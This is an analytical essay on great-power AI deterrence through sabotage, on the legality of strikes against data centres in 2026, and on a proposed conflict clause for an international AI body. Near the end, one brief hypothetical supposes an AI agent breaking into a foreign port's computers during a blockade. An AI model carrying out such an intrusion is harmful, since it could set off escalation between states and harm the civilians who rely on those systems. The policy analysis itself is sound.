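In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers will enforce limits on AI by sabotage, whether or not they sign a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. If a state seems close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of it, they expect a rival to disable its project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

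The argument is that a state would rather act early than wait for a rival to build an AI far more capable than people. If the rival kept control of the AI, it could dictate terms to everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. The threatened state could begin by spying on the developer's staff. It could then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run, or it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. A further step would be to bomb the data centre, and beyond that the state could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

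Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary and defence is impractical. Putting a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders could still sabotage it. If every government understands this, none should bid for dominance, and all have a reason to accept inspections, which show rivals that there is nothing to attack. The paper also recommends building large data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on what each kind of attack would mean.

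Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, soon questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to respond if it is attacked, and it would almost certainly notice an attack. A government that relied on sabotage would have to act before the danger arrived, based on its spies' reports. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem.

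Even good spies would wrongly suspect many harmless projects if dangerous ones were rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency watches 1,000 large AI projects, of which 20 are bids for dominance. If it recognises 90% of those and wrongly suspects 5% of the rest, it will flag 18 dangerous projects and 49 harmless ones, so about 73% of its targets will be harmless. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more widespread. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a data centre and report only whether it complies.

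Two parts of the proposal are also in tension. A government's readiness to attack has to be "common knowledge" to deter anyone. But according to the paper, one advantage of cyberattacks is that training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not realise that anyone interfered. If a developer mistakes sabotage for a faulty chip, the attack has not taught it to stop. Developers may also blame China for real chip faults and want revenge. Routine sabotage would also ruin the incident channel described earlier, since any intrusion that a government reported as an accident might have been an attack.

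Force may also only postpone the danger. In June 1981 Israel bombed and destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards. Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret on a much larger scale. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid and called it a serious threat to the entire safeguards system.

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so a government would have a weak legal case for bombing a data centre in peacetime to stop it. The IAEA and the OPCW have no troops and leave the use of force to the Council.

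An AI charter could likewise forbid members to attack each other in its name and send serious breaches to the Council. This would protect small countries from a neighbour that used a suspected breach as a pretext for attack. But the Council would not authorise force against any of its five permanent members, which can each veto its decisions and include the two countries with the most powerful AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let governments shut down a project together. If it took three of five governments to use the switch, no single one could do so out of malice or panic. However, the host country's engineers would have access to the data centre and might be able to disconnect the switch.

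Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that a desperate government would consider sabotage even if its treaties prohibited it, but that does not mean a charter should authorise it.

### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict governs what soldiers may attack, and it applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. A building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would, in the circumstances at the time, give the attacker a definite military advantage. Otherwise it is civilian. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test in detail.

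A data centre can meet the test if it stores military intelligence or runs software that helps an army plan attacks. The particular building must be serving the armed forces or about to do so, which means that its owner's contract with a defence ministry is not enough, nor is the fact that an army's model was trained there before the war. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. The lawyer Kubo Mačák says a data centre does not become a target merely by hosting propaganda accounts, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*.

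Suppose a data centre has 1,000 racks of servers. The army's targeting software runs on 50 of them, and the rest store civilian data, including the prescription records of several hospitals. The whole building is a lawful target, but the attacker must compare the expected civilian harm with the military gain. The United States and Israel hold that damage to the other 950 racks does not count in this comparison, because the building is a single military object. The Red Cross holds that this damage does count, and that the attacker must look for a narrower method, such as a cyberattack on the army's servers. Under both views, the attacker has to consider patients who could die because their doctors lost the records.

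If the army keeps copies of its data in several places, destroying one achieves little, so the law permits less civilian harm from the attack. Civilian backups protect civilians more directly. When a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the hosting company MiroHost, only about one client in 20 suffered, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

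Attacks on data centres became common in 2026, but the evidence for them varies:

| 2026 | Site | Attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain | Iran | Amazon confirmed the damage, and Iranian state television claimed the attacks |
| 5 March | At least two sites in Tehran | United States and Israel | Press reports |
| 23 September | MiroHost in Kyiv | Russia | The owner confirmed it |
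| October | Three Yandex sites in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir | Ukraine | Press reports; Yandex admitted an "incident" and power problems but did not at first give a cause |
| After the Yandex strikes | A Sberbank site in the Saratov region | Ukraine | Press reports; a company official said it did not affect operations |

The strikes on Amazon's data centres are the best documented. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls them the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres of this kind. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" the two sites in the Emirates and that one landed near the site in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that several banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported outages. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that was stored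 only at two of the sites, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

Iranian state media said the US military used AI hosted by Amazon for intelligence and war simulations. The US military does use Amazon's cloud, but there is no public evidence that it used these data centres, and it normally keeps its data in the United States or on its own bases. Iranian television said another aim of the strikes was to "identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's operations. If that was the aim, the strikes were unlawful, because an attacker must establish that a target is military before firing. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) describes the strikes as likely war crimes.

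The Yandex strikes are harder to judge. The Sasovo data centre, the company's largest, stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's arms industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. In *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*, the Kyiv Independent could not establish whether the target was the data centre or the plant. A researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thinks the strikes probably broke the law. But if Russian planners used the servers, as Politico's account suggests, Ukraine would have a reasonable defence.

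SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, and that governments and companies should take precautions to keep them from becoming targets. The precautions seem more achievable than a general ban on attacks. An army that wants to keep hospitals' servers safe can stop renting space beside them. But separate military data centres would show an enemy which buildings to strike. A defence ministry might therefore prefer to keep sharing data centres with hospitals, although the law already requires it to keep military objects apart from civilians as far as it can.

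### A conflict clause for an AI body

A charter could combine these precedents in a clause with seven rules:

1. This clause applies to any armed conflict or blockade between members.
2. Members keep sending incident warnings and keep their records. If they have cut direct contact, they use the body's secretariat.
3. A member may pause inspections that would endanger the inspectors. It leaves seals and cameras in place, and the chief inspector decides when the danger has passed.
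4. Members exchange lists of civilian data centres and chip factories every year and do not attack them. A site loses this protection while armed forces use it.
5. The council may cut off a member from shared chips, money and seats, but its duties continue.
6. Withdrawal takes one year, in peace or war.
7. No member may use force to enforce the charter.

Suppose the United States and China have accepted this, and Taiwan takes part as a separate territory. Chinese coast guard ships then begin turning back vessels bound for Taiwan. Nobody fires a shot, and the Chinese government calls the operation a customs inspection in its own waters.

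The clause fails at the first rule. The International Law Commission's commentary favours treating a blockade as an armed conflict even without fighting, but its definition of armed conflict concerns force between states. Beijing would reply that Taiwan is not a state and that China's coast guard is not at war with anybody. The drafters would do better to avoid depending on anyone's status and apply the rules whenever a member's ships or aircraft stop traffic to a listed site for more than 72 hours, whatever the member calls the action.

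The ban on attacks would not help the chip factories much. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only about two weeks' supply of natural gas, so a blockade could shut the factories down without damaging them. The drafters could forbid members to cut off a listed site's power, but that would effectively ban a blockade of Taiwan, and Beijing would never sign it. The rule might still discourage missile strikes, since all three governments would probably like the factories to survive. Even then, Beijing could argue that a plant making chips for American weapons has lost its protection.

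Inspectors already in Hsinchu could stay, but their replacements would have to pass the Chinese ships. The body would need a route agreed beforehand, as at Zaporizhzhia. Nobody would be in danger yet in China or the United States, so inspections there should continue under the third rule. But each government could refuse inspectors visas for fear of spying. The inspectorate should expect to rely on seals and cameras for some time.

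Incident warnings have the best chance of surviving. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese port's computers during the blockade, Beijing might take it for the start of an American attack, and both governments would want to prevent that mistake. China stopped talking to the American military in 2022 in a dispute over Taiwan, but it might accept a message from an international secretariat more easily than a call from the Pentagon.

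Governments sympathetic to Taiwan would meanwhile want the council to cut China off from the shared chips. Beijing would probably respond by stopping what remained of the inspections in China, whatever the fifth rule required, so these governments would have to decide whether the penalty was worth losing the inspections.

A one-year notice requirement would make it hard for China to leave the body just before the blockade without warning everyone and giving Washington and Taipei a year to prepare. If China wanted to surprise them, it would stay in the body and break whichever rules interfered with the blockade.
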